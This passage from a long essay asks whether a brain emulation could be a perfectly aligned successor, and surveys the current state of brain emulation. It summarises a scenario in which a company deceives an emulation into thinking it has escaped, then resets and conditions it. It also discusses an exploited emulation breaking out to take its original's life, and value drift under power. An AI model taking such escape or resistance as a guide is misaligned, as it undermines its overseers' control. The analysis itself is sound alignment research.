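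None of this gives an emulation much of an advantage. A new copy of the bookseller avoids Sobel's objection because nobody has idealized it, but it can match only her present opinions. If its makers give it full information and a century to think, it becomes an ideal adviser, and both objections apply to it.

### One end point or several

Wyeth accepts convergent reflection as basically right, but guessed that a person's values may not always settle in one place. Dai replied that this was another view on his list, divergent reflection. Wyeth therefore doubts the feature that distinguishes the two views.

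*Constructive Alignment* reviews decades of good evidence that, in the short run, preferences depend on accidents. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the figures are equivalent. They express different preferences when asked to choose between options than when asked to put a price on them. After a choice, they tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, most often when they didn't already have a firm preference.

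This last effect could produce divergence, because asking someone what she wants could help to create the answer. Suppose the bookseller has no settled preference between the niece and the museum, and on Monday someone makes her choose. She picks the museum, perhaps because she has just walked past it, and afterwards values it a little more. On Tuesday she picks it again with more conviction. Had she walked past her niece's house on Monday instead, she might have picked her niece and grown equally convinced of that choice.

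But these studies concern choices made over minutes or years under ordinary conditions. They don't show that the conclusions of someone who knew about framing effects, and had centuries to correct for them, would still depend on framing. The evidence for long-run convergence is no better, because nobody has observed a person finish reflecting.

Other people can also push values in odd directions. In a draft he posted under *Reminder: Morality is unsolved* in October 2025, Dai argues that competition for status often magnifies some accidental part of a society's morality, while its members experience the change as moral progress. His example is filial piety in China, which eventually produced moral exemplars who cut off pieces of their own flesh to make medicinal broth for a sick parent. He asks what the real values are of someone who has no interest in careful philosophy and whose values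 can change like this through ordinary contact with others, a description he thinks fits most of humanity.

The bookseller could try to prevent such drift by choosing now the conditions for her reflection. Carlsmith identifies a circularity in theories of this kind. If she should choose the conditions that her idealized self would approve of, she first needs to know which idealized self to consult, and that depends on the conditions. He concludes that, without strong assumptions about the facts, idealization can't supply a privileged standard of value. She can still make mistakes about how to get what she already wants, but it is up to her how much authority to give to various hypothetical versions of herself.

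A self-described anti-realist (someone who denies that there are moral facts) replied to Dai's draft that reflection can go badly even if it has no single correct result. Most people would agree that the bookseller shouldn't reflect while drunk or in the company of someone who wants her book. Ruling out bad conditions might leave several acceptable conclusions.

Suppose 60% of acceptable reflections end with the museum and 40% with the niece. Two independent emulations of the bookseller would then disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If "perfectly aligned" means agreeing with the conclusion she would reach, no successor can qualify, not even an emulation, because there is no single conclusion she would reach.

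A more useful definition would accept any successor that avoids whatever all her acceptable conclusions rule out. If selling the first edition to a dealer is worse than giving it to the museum under every one of those conclusions, the successor mustn't sell it to the dealer when the museum would take it. It may choose either the museum or the niece, because the conclusions differ on which is better. This is similar to how gaps in her preferences were treated earlier, except that the disagreement is now between the people she might become.

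The definition has to apply to whole policies. Suppose she owns ten rare books, and every acceptable way of reflecting would lead her to believe they belong together, sometimes at the museum and sometimes with the niece. A successor that decided book by book could send five to each. Each decision would agree with a conclusion she might reach, but she would reject the split whichever conclusion she reached. An emulation that had made up its mind would keep the collection together without being told to, while anyone writing a specification would have to think of this requirement.

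Under this definition, divergence makes both paths easier, because more conclusions are acceptable. It makes emulation necessary only for a person who wants the accidents of her own thinking to decide between them, and who would feel cheated by a successor that picked an acceptable conclusion some other way.

### Building on a contested view

Dai asked Wyeth whether it was acceptable to base an alignment plan on a metaethical assumption when philosophers disagree so widely and are unlikely to agree in time. Dai added that everyone seems to do this.

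In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, about 62% of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and about 26% favoured anti-realism. Taken at face value, this puts the majority nearer to the first two views in Dai's table than to the one Wyeth prefers. But some realists may believe only in facts about what human beings should value, which is compatible with several of the views. The survey also had no question about whether there is a correct way to translate drives into preferences.

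In *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics*, from November 2025, Dai compares metaethics to cryptography. As an intern, he quickly broke a random number generator that a confident colleague had designed for a product. Cryptographers learn from such episodes not to rely on their own inventions until others have tried hard to break them. Philosophers can rarely refute an idea so decisively, because its defenders can accept any strange consequence a critic points out. Dai doesn't mind people inventing metaethical theories, but he objects to building highly consequential systems that depend on them.

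He gives examples of what could go wrong. If there are objective moral truths, an AI should look for them and aligning it with human values is the wrong goal, but an AI that looks for them when there are none could be disastrous. An AI built on the assumption that people can't be wrong about their values wouldn't help them think about those values, which would also be disastrous if they can be wrong. He suggests that designers explain, for every position people currently hold, why their scheme would turn out at least acceptably if that position were true.

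Neither approach passes this test easily. An emulation of the bookseller does fairly well if values come from reflection, but may fail if there are facts she would never find. A specification with a fixed translation rule does well only if the rule is correct. A specification that refers to what she would conclude with expert help might do acceptably under more of the views, but it depends on the experts.

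Commenters objected that metaethics has no equivalent of the well-tested algorithms that cryptographers tell amateurs to use. Dai agrees, and thinks the designers should admit this to their managers and governments and support a pause. Another commenter argued that disagreement alone is no reason for doubt, since one can ask where each side's intuitions come from and discount the suspect ones. This is reasonable advice, but people on both sides can follow it and discount each other's intuitions.

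*Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* describes the options for anyone who builds a very powerful AI while philosophical problems remain open:

- *Normative AI.* People solve all the problems in advance and program in the answers. Philosophers have worked on some of them for centuries, and the builders would also have to foresee every problem the AI might ever meet.
- *Black-box metaphilosophical AI.* The AI uses the minds of human philosophers to solve problems, although its builders don't understand what doing philosophy consists of. It is hard to test or repair something that nobody understands. Dai puts Christiano's formalization in this group.
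- *White-box metaphilosophical AI.* People come to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it as an algorithm. Dai considers this perhaps the most promising option, mainly because few people have tried it, but sees little sign of progress.

An emulation of the bookseller would be a black box too, with a shopkeeper inside it instead of a philosopher.

People could also leave the philosophy until later. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended this option in the comments on Dai (2019), *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. He was most optimistic about AI that stays open to correction by overseers who care about getting the answers right and could use its help to find them. Dai worried that the AI's questions might distort the overseers' values. He also thought AI probably wouldn't help much with understanding philosophical reasoning if people had made little progress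 on it by the time AI reached human level, but Shah saw no argument for this second claim.

In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai estimates that understanding philosophical reasoning may take at least several decades, judging by fields such as metaethics. This fits the length of the pause he wants. Wyeth would also like a pause but doesn't think a very long one is achievable, because governments would have to impose ever stricter controls as computing got cheaper.

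## Would an emulation itself be a perfectly aligned successor?

Suppose a company can scan the bookseller's brain without harming her and run the copy a hundred times faster than she thinks. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth offers a similar fast copy of his own brain as proof that a smarter agent can share a weaker one's aims. He expects the copy to be sentimental about its original, as he already is when he imagines not knowing which of the two he will become. He thinks the original would root for his more competent copy in return.

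The argument works best for aims like protecting Wyeth's family, because "my family" refers to the same people whether Wyeth or his emulation is thinking about them. But Wyeth also wants to be personally involved in protecting them and in preventing human extinction, and he admits it isn't clear how far the emulation's involvement would satisfy that wish. He thinks it would "to a substantial degree". The match would be closer if he were more sentimental, and he imagines that it becomes essentially perfect in the limit. So even on his own account, perfect alignment is something a suitable person might approach.

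He thinks strong upload sufficiency is approximately true of some people, because their emulations, unlike other people's, would be attached enough to them to serve as a "slave" in most circumstances. Torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original, but he considers that a small part of what might happen. People also differ in how indexical their values are, meaning how much those values refer to the person who holds them, and even a flawlessly scanned emulation can fail on indexical values.

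### Who proves the theorem?

The bookseller wants to prove a certain theorem herself. Before the scan, only one woman could be the "I" in that wish, but afterwards there are two candidates. Suppose the emulation has three options, with invented odds:

| What the emulation does | Emulation proves it first | Original proves it first | One of them proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone and keeps its notes private | 80% | 5% | 85% |
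| Works on it and shares its notes | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| Leaves the theorem alone and tutors her | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The emulation should tutor the woman in the shop if "I" means her, work alone if "I" means the emulation, and share its notes if either of them counts as "I".

Because an exact copy would have the same wish, it would take "I" to mean itself and work alone. Her chance would then be 5% instead of 50%.

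She may never have decided which reading she intends, since she has never needed to. Theories of personal identity offer some help. Chalmers contrasts an optimistic view, that an upload is the same person as the original, with a pessimistic view, that it is someone else. The optimistic view is awkward when both exist, because the woman in the shop is at least as good a candidate for being the original person. He thinks an optimist should treat the case as fission, as if surgeons had put the two halves of a brain into separate bodies. Derek Parfit suggested in 1984 that someone who splits this way is identical to neither result but survives as both, and that survival is what matters. If the bookseller agrees with Parfit, she has some reason to say that either the woman in the shop or the upload may prove the theorem.

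Philosophers disagree about this. A 2009 survey asked 931 of them about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys someone's body and builds a duplicate from new matter. About 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% thought the person dies. But even the right theory of identity would not settle what the bookseller wants. She could believe that she survives as both the emulation and the woman at the kitchen table, and still want the theorem to come from the woman.

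A gradual upload would avoid having two candidates for who "I" refers to. Chalmers imagines engineers replacing 1% of a brain each month with circuits that do the same job, until none of the original is left after 100 months. He is reasonably confident that the person would survive this. If he is right, she wouldn't have handed her affairs to anybody. She would have become faster herself, with no separate original to compare her with.

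### Why a description can't replace "I"

The company could try to remove the ambiguity by replacing "I" with a description, such as "the woman who owns the shop on the high street". *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979) shows why this changes the thought. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, who was in fact him. He believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped looking only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

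The belief "John Perry is making a mess" doesn't explain why Perry stopped, unless he also believed "I am John Perry", which again uses "I". More detailed descriptions have the same problem, and they may not be true of the person who uses them. Perry might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, but forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket. His belief that the bearded philosopher was making a mess would then be false, although he was making one.

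David Lewis, another philosopher, made a related point in the same year with a story about two gods. One throws down manna from the tallest mountain, and the other throws down thunderbolts from the coldest. Each knows every fact about the world they share, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis concluded that believing something can mean ascribing a property to oneself, and he applied the same account to desires. Philosophers still dispute whether words like "I" are essential in this way. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) maintains that some are, at least in the sense he originally meant.

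The bookseller and her emulation could be in the gods' position. Suppose they wake in identical rooms, each knowing all about the scan and wanting to prove the theorem herself. Then a screen in one room shows the words "You are the emulation". The emulation's wishes haven't changed, and it has learned nothing about what the world contains. But it now knows that working alone would satisfy its wish and that tutoring the bookseller would not.

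### Selfishness in a theory about whole worlds

In UDT, the utility function ranks complete histories of the world, and a history doesn't specify which person in it is the agent. Two agents with the same utility function must therefore rank histories the same way, regardless of which of them benefits. If the bookseller and her emulation were such agents, they would agree about who should prove the theorem. But if an ordinary selfish person were copied, each copy would favour itself.

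Dai considers three designs for a selfish agent in *Where do selfish values come from?*:

- The agent values certain perceptions of its own, such as feelings of pleasure.
- The agent has a fixed utility function over worlds that contains a detailed description of the agent.
- The agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

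He rules out the fixed function as an account of people because nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain. Agents with either of the other two designs would want to change themselves. Before the toss they would want to be agents that pay Omega, but after seeing the coin land heads they would refuse to pay.

The discussion under Dai's essay contains a simpler example. An egoist who cares only about her own pleasure is about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, she wants her future self to choose the two units. But the copy that chooses will care only about its own pleasure, so it will take the one unit. She can predict this before she is copied, so she would want to become a different kind of agent first.

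The bookseller can likewise foresee that an exact copy will sometimes choose against what she wants now. If she is selfish enough, she would not endorse it as her successor, and would ask the company to change the copy's wishes before switching it on. Dai later wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that indexical values "are not reflectively consistent", and that UDT avoids the problem only by assuming that agents don't have such values.

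It's unclear whether she would keep such values after reflection. Dai suggests that she could freeze her selfishness as it is now, or she might decide that letting her experiences narrow her concern was a mistake and rewind her values to what they were before. If she rewound them to before her first observation, she wouldn't be selfish at all. He doesn't know whether she should freeze her values or rewind them.

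Selfish wishes are less of a problem for a successor that isn't a copy. One commenter replied to Dai that a person can care about herself by pointing to herself, without needing a full description. The pointer is like a number in a computer's memory that gives the position of some data on that computer's disk. The number still leads to the same data if someone moves the whole computer, but on another computer it leads to something else. When the company copies the bookseller's brain, it copies the pointer too, and the copied pointer leads to the emulation instead of the bookseller.

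Another comment in the discussion points out that caring about a particular individual is a stable goal for an agent that isn't that individual. A machine could rank histories by whether the woman on the high street proves the theorem, and tutor her accordingly. Her selfish goal would become the machine's goal for someone else, which fits easily into a utility function over worlds. The builders would still need a reliable way to pick her out, as with any goal specified by reference.

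### Does self-reference favour emulation?

Wyeth draws the opposite conclusion from self-reference, in an argument based largely on the thinking of AI alignment researcher Abram Demski. A mind with limited capacity can't represent the whole world, so it benefits from noticing its own errors. The bookseller might learn that she always underprices poetry, which is a belief about her own judgement as well as about books. Since a mind's picture of the world contains many beliefs like this, and its values seem to be built on that picture, Wyeth expects its values to refer to the mind itself too. For example, he wants to solve mathematical problems himself for the next ten thousand years, and wouldn't be satisfied if someone else solved them.

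The step from beliefs to values is the weak part of this argument. Someone reading a map of a town may need an arrow marking where she stands, but she can still care about the whole town. If her values do refer to her, they could do so with a short pointer, as Dai's commenter suggested.

The argument is more convincing for values that refer to how the bookseller thinks. Suppose she wants the kind of curiosity she has to go on exploring. An emulation could satisfy this wish by existing and being curious. A machine that thought quite differently couldn't, but it could still fulfill the wish by making an emulation of her and giving it a library. Wyeth half-concedes this, since he complains about alien agents rising to power but makes an exception for one that uploads him right away. So even if such wishes require an emulation to exist, the successor doesn't have to be one.

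If the bookseller wants to run her affairs personally, no outside agent can satisfy that wish, however well it knows her. An emulation can satisfy it if she would regard the copy as herself. If she wouldn't, the emulation fails too, and she can have no perfectly aligned successor. Wyeth says that a person's values have to be "re-centered" on the emulation, and acknowledges that this can fail if the values are highly indexical.

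### Twenty-seven years in a day

Even if the emulation starts with the right values, it may not keep them. Wyeth thinks an upload made once would tend to drift away from its original, and would have to study her continually to keep up with her goals. He suspects that in most cases near-perfect alignment would eventually decay into caring about her at least a little, or perhaps less than that. Speed makes this worse, because an emulation running a hundred times faster than the bookseller lives nearly two years in each of her weeks. At 10,000 times her speed, it lives about 27 years in each of her days, and Wyeth suggests that an upload running that fast might go insane if everything around it stayed slow.

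A commenter on his essay, whose own values had changed over ten years, expected a much faster copy to diverge quickly. Someone replied that people usually endorse how their values have changed, so the divergence needn't be bad. The person replying also felt protective of who they had been ten or fifteen years earlier, and found it hard to imagine wanting that earlier self dead.

The commenter wasn't impressed by this endorsement. They estimated that 70% of it is a tautology, since people value whatever they value now, 20% is a habit of justifying past decisions, and only 10% is real agreement, in which the past self would have approved of the change if asked. The commenter said that at four or five, you would probably have wanted the money you have today spent on sweets and toys. The person replying said they had wanted to play with swords at four and still did, and that adults' values are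 more stable than children's. The commenter accepted that adults' values are more stable but thought they still change over decades, and that even older people are bad at predicting what they will want in ten years.

The commenter is right that the bookseller's approval matters rather than the emulation's. An emulation that has drifted for a century will approve of its own values whatever they have become, so its approval is no evidence that it is still aligned with her. If the bookseller is still alive, she can question it regularly. But the emulation would have had years to prepare its answers, and it could easily win her over to views she would otherwise have rejected.

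Any drift in the successor's values is a failure if it has to match her present choices, but if it has to match what she would conclude after reflection, some of the changes may be ones she would have made herself. The dispute doesn't establish which changes those are. It does give some support to weak upload sufficiency, because most people feel some affection for who they used to be. But this may not hold over longer periods, since the commenter could imagine being horrified by a future self after hundreds of years of drift.

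The company could prevent drift by restarting the emulation from the saved scan every month. The emulation would keep the values it started with, but it would forget everything it had learned and everyone it had come to know since the scan.

### Emma

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that uses this method and many harsher ones. In 2080 a company called OpenMind makes an emulation, Emma, from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The evidence in their story suggests that she is conscious, and her abilities are at least those of a normal adult. OpenMind wants her to be safe as well as useful:

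- It puts her in virtual worlds where her interests conflict with humanity's, and often deceives her into thinking that she has escaped. When she makes an undesirable choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again.
- It induces stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it.
- It gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values.
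- It resets her often, since she does office work best when she believes that she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday.

One stage of this lasts about 10 million years in her experience and just under two years on the company's clocks. Bradley and Saad use the story to argue that aligning an AI system that deserves moral consideration could easily involve serious wrongs, including deceiving it, destroying it and making it suffer. They don't predict that a typical emulation will have this life or claim that aligning one ethically is impossible.

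Emma's story doesn't directly test whether an emulation would be aligned with its original, because she isn't a copy of one person and OpenMind wants her to serve humanity in general. But treating an emulation of the bookseller the way Emma is treated would defeat the purpose of creating it as a successor. Wyeth's argument assumes that the emulation has the original's values because nobody has changed them. Each adjustment that made the emulation more obedient would also make it less like the bookseller. An aversion to reflection would be especially damaging if the emulation is supposed to find out what she would want after thinking carefully.

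Mistreatment also gives an emulation a motive to turn against its original. Wyeth accepts that if he forced his emulation to work constantly for nothing, it might try to break out and steal his life, which it would see as taking back its own. He wouldn't exploit his emulation, but other people may be less scrupulous. One commenter worried that people could keep emulations on private servers and do anything to them undetected. The commenter argued that large differences in power have often led to abuse, and that uploading would allow larger ones than ever. The reply was that a great deal of work will go into preventing this once uploading looks practical.

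Treating the emulation kindly wouldn't remove every conflict of interest between it and the bookseller, even though both remember buying the shop and both love the niece. *3. Uploading*, an essay on the ethics of emulated minds, proposes that a person and all her copies should share a single vote and a single set of human rights, so that nobody gains influence by making copies. The rule seems fair to everyone else, but whatever the emulation gets would come out of the bookseller's share.

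The company could remove the conflict by editing out the emulation's wish for a life of its own, though it wouldn't need to if she is one of the devoted people Wyeth describes. Otherwise, the company has to either accept an emulation that competes with her or alter the emulation without being able to ask it first.

### A shopkeeper with great power

*3. Uploading* also argues that people who trust emulations with great power forget that humans are not aligned with one another. An emulation would have a person's desires, including self-preservation, and some people abuse power, as Stalin did. A properly aligned agent would want only what is best for those it serves. The essay argues that not even very good parents are that selfless, and concludes that we need aligned AI to make uploading safe.

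This is a serious objection to giving an emulation control over other people, but a perfectly aligned successor only has to serve its original. An emulation of Stalin might have served Stalin very well. To protect other people from a bad emulation, Wyeth proposes emulating many people, more than ten and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the rest could band together against it. *3. Uploading* is less hopeful, because someone with an IQ raised to 1,000 would be no match for a tyrant who had raised his to 10,000.

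Power could also make the emulation betray the bookseller's values. She may sincerely despise landlords who evict shopkeepers, but she has never owned a street. Suppose her emulation comes to own one, is right about rents for thirty years while everyone else is wrong, and starts evicting shopkeepers who ignore its advice. It might be doing what she would have done with the same power and experience. Whether that makes it aligned with her depends on whether her values are the ones she has now or the ones that power would give her. If she would be appalled today to hear about the evictions, she has a good reason not to want an exact copy of herself in charge of a street.

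The emulation would also make the same kinds of ordinary errors she does, and power would make them more harmful. Her bad guesses about suppliers cost her a few hundred pounds each, and she usually finds out before she has made many. If the emulation ran a large pension fund, equally bad guesses could ruin thousands of people in an afternoon. If it relied on advisers or better tools to avoid such errors, its choices would depend on more than an emulation of her.

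### The emulation's own successor

Running faster doesn't make the emulation better at every kind of thinking. Even with a thousand years to work, it may fail to solve a problem that the bookseller couldn't have solved in that time. Wyeth guesses that human brains are so inefficient that emulations would fall further and further behind AI systems built in other ways. One commenter imagined a rival company whose artificial minds could hold a million items in working memory instead of about seven. Wyeth hopes that regulation would stop such a company, or that emulations would find a safe way to improve themselves.

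To compete with minds like these, the emulation would have to redesign itself or build something smarter. It would then be in the bookseller's original position, trying to hand its affairs to a more capable agent that wants exactly what it wants. If strong upload necessity also holds for the emulation, its only perfectly aligned successor would be another emulation of it, which could think faster but would not be smarter in any other way.

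Small risks would also add up. If each redesign had an independent 99% chance of preserving the emulation's values, the chance of preserving them through fifty redesigns would be about 61%.

The emulation would be better placed to solve the problem than the bookseller was. It could write ordinary software that works for reasons it understands, although Wyeth doubts that such tools would be enough. If it ran a hundred times faster than a person and had the right training, it could do ten years of alignment research in about five weeks. But this research may not succeed, because it would have to work out how an agent can trust a successor whose choices it can't predict, and nobody has solved that problem.

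An emulation can't predict every move of a better chess player, because it could then play those moves itself and would be just as good. It has to trust the other player for more general reasons, such as knowing that she wants to win and is good at chess. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge, a novelist who wrote about minds smarter than ours. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a section on it, and Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote a paper about it in 2015.

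In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. If each version of an agent trusts the next, so that it has no motive to change some property they share, they say that the property "tiles", like a pattern repeated across a floor. By this definition, the egoist in the copying example doesn't trust her exact copy, because she would rather change it first.

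Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling in 2013 for agents that act only when they can prove that an action meets some standard, such as safety. Suppose such an agent wants to build a successor with the same axioms and rule. It can't foresee the successor's actions, so it has to prove in general that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. Because the successor uses the same axioms, the agent would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

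A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents a consistent agent from proving, in general, that a successor with the same axioms will reason reliably. Löb showed that if a reasonably powerful system of axioms can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true", it can already prove S. For example, a system that could prove "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" could also prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't give a general guarantee for its own proofs. The agent could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor would need a still weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

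An emulation of the bookseller could still trust others without a proof, just as she trusts her manager. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't prove that such agents would trust their successors.

Demski and colleagues offer some first results of this kind for UDT. They start with UDT1.1, which picks its best response to every possible situation in advance. Suppose it can either rewrite its program on Tuesday so that it will sell the shop on Wednesday, or act the same way on Tuesday but leave its program unchanged, and still sell the shop on Wednesday. If the world responds only to what the agent does, and not to how it thinks, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never has a positive reason to rewrite itself.

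They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that chose everything in advance never has to trust a later version of itself to work something out. An agent that had already found its best response to every situation would also have no use for a smarter successor.

Dai's original version of UDT is more realistic in this respect, because it decides what to do in each situation as it arises. But its separate decisions can clash, as with the two copies bidding for a book, or settle on a worse outcome than necessary. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice. It knows which turn it is on, but its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red on the other turn, red has the higher expected payoff, so it may press red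 both times and get only $5. Demski and colleagues prove that this version has no reason to modify itself either, assuming that such traps don't occur. They admit that the proof relies too heavily on this assumption, which amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They then look for assumptions that would make it reason more realistically about its later choices, and describe all their results as preliminary sketches.

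None of this yet helps an emulation of the bookseller, which wouldn't follow UDT and might have the indexical values that UDT leaves out. To build something smarter than itself, it would have to rely on tests, arguments and its own judgement, as the bookseller did when she considered the emulation. It could instead choose not to build anything smarter and remain a fast shopkeeper. That would be safer for the bookseller's values, as long as nobody else built a mind that could take the shop from them both.

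## How close is either path to being built?

Nobody can yet scan the bookseller's brain and run a copy of it. That would take recordings of her neurons at work, a map of how they connect, and a computer model that combines the two. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks any serious emulation needs the wiring, some cells other than neurons, signals such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and connections that change with experience. No model of any animal has all of these, not even of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons.

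### From worms to people

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the work on five animals in 2025. Coverage falls quickly as brains get larger.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | All, in about ten worms | About half | Basic movement |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80%, roughly once a second | Holding position in moving water |
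| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All, in both sexes | Tens of thousands | Feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About a million | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 0.00007% of the brain | Small patches, in patients | Feasibility runs only |

The largest complete map, of a male fruit fly, covers 166,700 neurons in the brain and the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. People spent 44 person-years correcting the computer's tracing, and the journal *Cell* published the result on 3 September 2026, according to *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The bookseller has about half a million times as many neurons as this fly.

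The largest simulation, run in 2024 by researchers at Fudan University, had 86 billion neurons, as many as she has. It used 14,000 graphics processors and took about ten hours to produce five minutes of brain activity. Schons calls even this effort basic, because the researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Computers can handle a model of this size, but the run doesn't show that the model thinks like the man who was scanned, because an MRI scan can't show individual connections.

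The largest model that anyone has tested against an animal's behaviour is much smaller. Philip Shiu and colleagues published it in 2024, basing it on the wiring of a whole fly brain. When they fed artificial sugar signals into its taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced the activity behind feeding and grooming. But most of its neurons were inactive during these tests, and it couldn't reproduce flight, learning or courtship.

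### The fly in the video

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating banana, with a display of flickering neurons alongside. Its chief executive wrote that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon also planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

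*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the demonstration worked. Eon connected Shiu's brain model to a virtual body that other researchers had already trained to walk and groom. When the virtual fly touched sugar or collected dust, the program activated the matching sensory neurons and ran the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and translated it into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom", which the body used its earlier training to carry out. Eon's model had none of the roughly 15,000 nerve cord neurons that turn such commands into leg movements in a real fly.

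A short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have replaced the brain model, and the video would have looked much the same. Eon acknowledged many of these limits in its technical account, including that it had chosen some of the links between brain and body fairly arbitrarily. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body trained this well can produce fly-like behaviour even from random signals. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, wants anyone who claims to have emulated a brain to show that the emulation's internal activity matches a living brain's and that it carries the memories of a particular individual.

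The September map includes the nerve cord, so researchers can now try to connect a brain model to a body through the fly's own wiring. Within days of the map's publication, a graduate student posted a video from the game Minecraft of a virtual fly he said he had built with the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Other people had virtual flies playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind such demonstrations, and most of those whose code he found didn't run a complete loop from the fly's senses to its movements. One developer said that his fly, which slashes at blocks in time to music, had trained on a single song and couldn't play others.

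People could make the same mistake about an emulation of the bookseller. If someone connected a poor copy of her brain to a language model trained to chat like a shopkeeper, her friends could take the charm and good sense in the model's replies for hers.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A wiring diagram records how many connections run from each neuron to every other neuron. As Mineault points out, it doesn't record how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how readily each neuron fires. Shiu's model gave every neuron the same electrical properties and multiplied all the connection counts by one constant, which the researchers found by trial and error.

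This worked as well as it did partly because wiring varies little from one fly to the next and determines much of what flies do. What a mammal's cortex does depends more on learning. The bookseller learned her attachment to her mother's first edition, so success with flies is weak evidence that a wiring diagram would capture it.

In 2023, David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, proposed a crash programme to create human uploads so that alignment researchers could think faster. He thought it might produce them before 2040 with unlimited funding. The most detailed public argument about the missing parts is *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, in which he discusses the programme with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and the discussion's organiser.

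Davidad first explains why an emulation might be able to ignore most of the brain's chemistry. People react within fractions of a second, so individual neurons must respond even faster. In that time chemicals can drift only across the tiny gap between two neurons, and all other signaling must be electrical. Because voltages exist only across membranes, the processing behind a quick thought must happen in the membranes and the gaps.

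Membranes contain many kinds of protein, which make neurons respond at different speeds and to different signals. Davidad suspects that the amounts of these proteins store much of what a person remembers. He was about 70% confident that measuring them would be a serious obstacle, and about 30% confident that glia, the cells that surround neurons and affect how signals travel, would be one. A powerful X-ray source might image a whole human brain in about a year, but it can distinguish few proteins. Visible-light microscopes can distinguish more but are slower.

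The argument from speed also doesn't cover slow changes that matter for a successor. The bookseller refuses an offer in a second, but she might come to regret the refusal over the next ten years, while connections in her brain grow and disappear and hormones change her moods. An emulation without these processes might answer today's questions correctly and still be unable to reflect as she would.

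Mapping the bookseller's brain with present methods would also mean killing her or waiting until she died. To map the connections, researchers chemically fix a dead brain and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, so they have to record its activity beforehand. With this technology, Chalmers's living original, BioDave, could not meet his copy, DigiDave, and nobody could ask the bookseller whether her copy had got her wishes right.

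### How much, and how long?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first roundworm to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping a mouse's neurons would cost $7 billion and mapping a human's would cost $8.6 trillion. For a human map to cost less than $100 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to little more than a dollar.

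In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for correcting tracing errors. Schons now thinks $100 million and about five years could be enough. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size and photograph it with ordinary light, label each neuron with its own colour, and use AI to correct most of the tracing errors. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain this way.

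The map is only one part of an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the cost of a project for an animal with under a million neurons in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a mouse project at $1 billion or more, and a human one at $10 billion or more. The human figure can only be a starting point, because the map alone would cost $86 billion at a dollar per neuron. The summary expects emulations of insects or small fish to be possible within a decade, and identifies experimental data as the main shortage. Schons and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* both expect the first human emulation in the next few decades.

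AI could shorten this, but it would help some steps more than others. In the debate about davidad's plan, the participants expected AI to help soonest with reading images, where it had made a difference since 2017, and then with modelling. They expected building and repairing thousands of instruments to be among the last steps it could automate. The Minecraft fly fits this ranking, since the software took about two days and the map took ten years. One participant worried most about a simulation that disagrees with the living tissue. The fault might lie in the program, the scan, the experiment or a process researchers had missed, and with enough adjustable numbers they could make a wrong model fit.

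### Learning her from what she does

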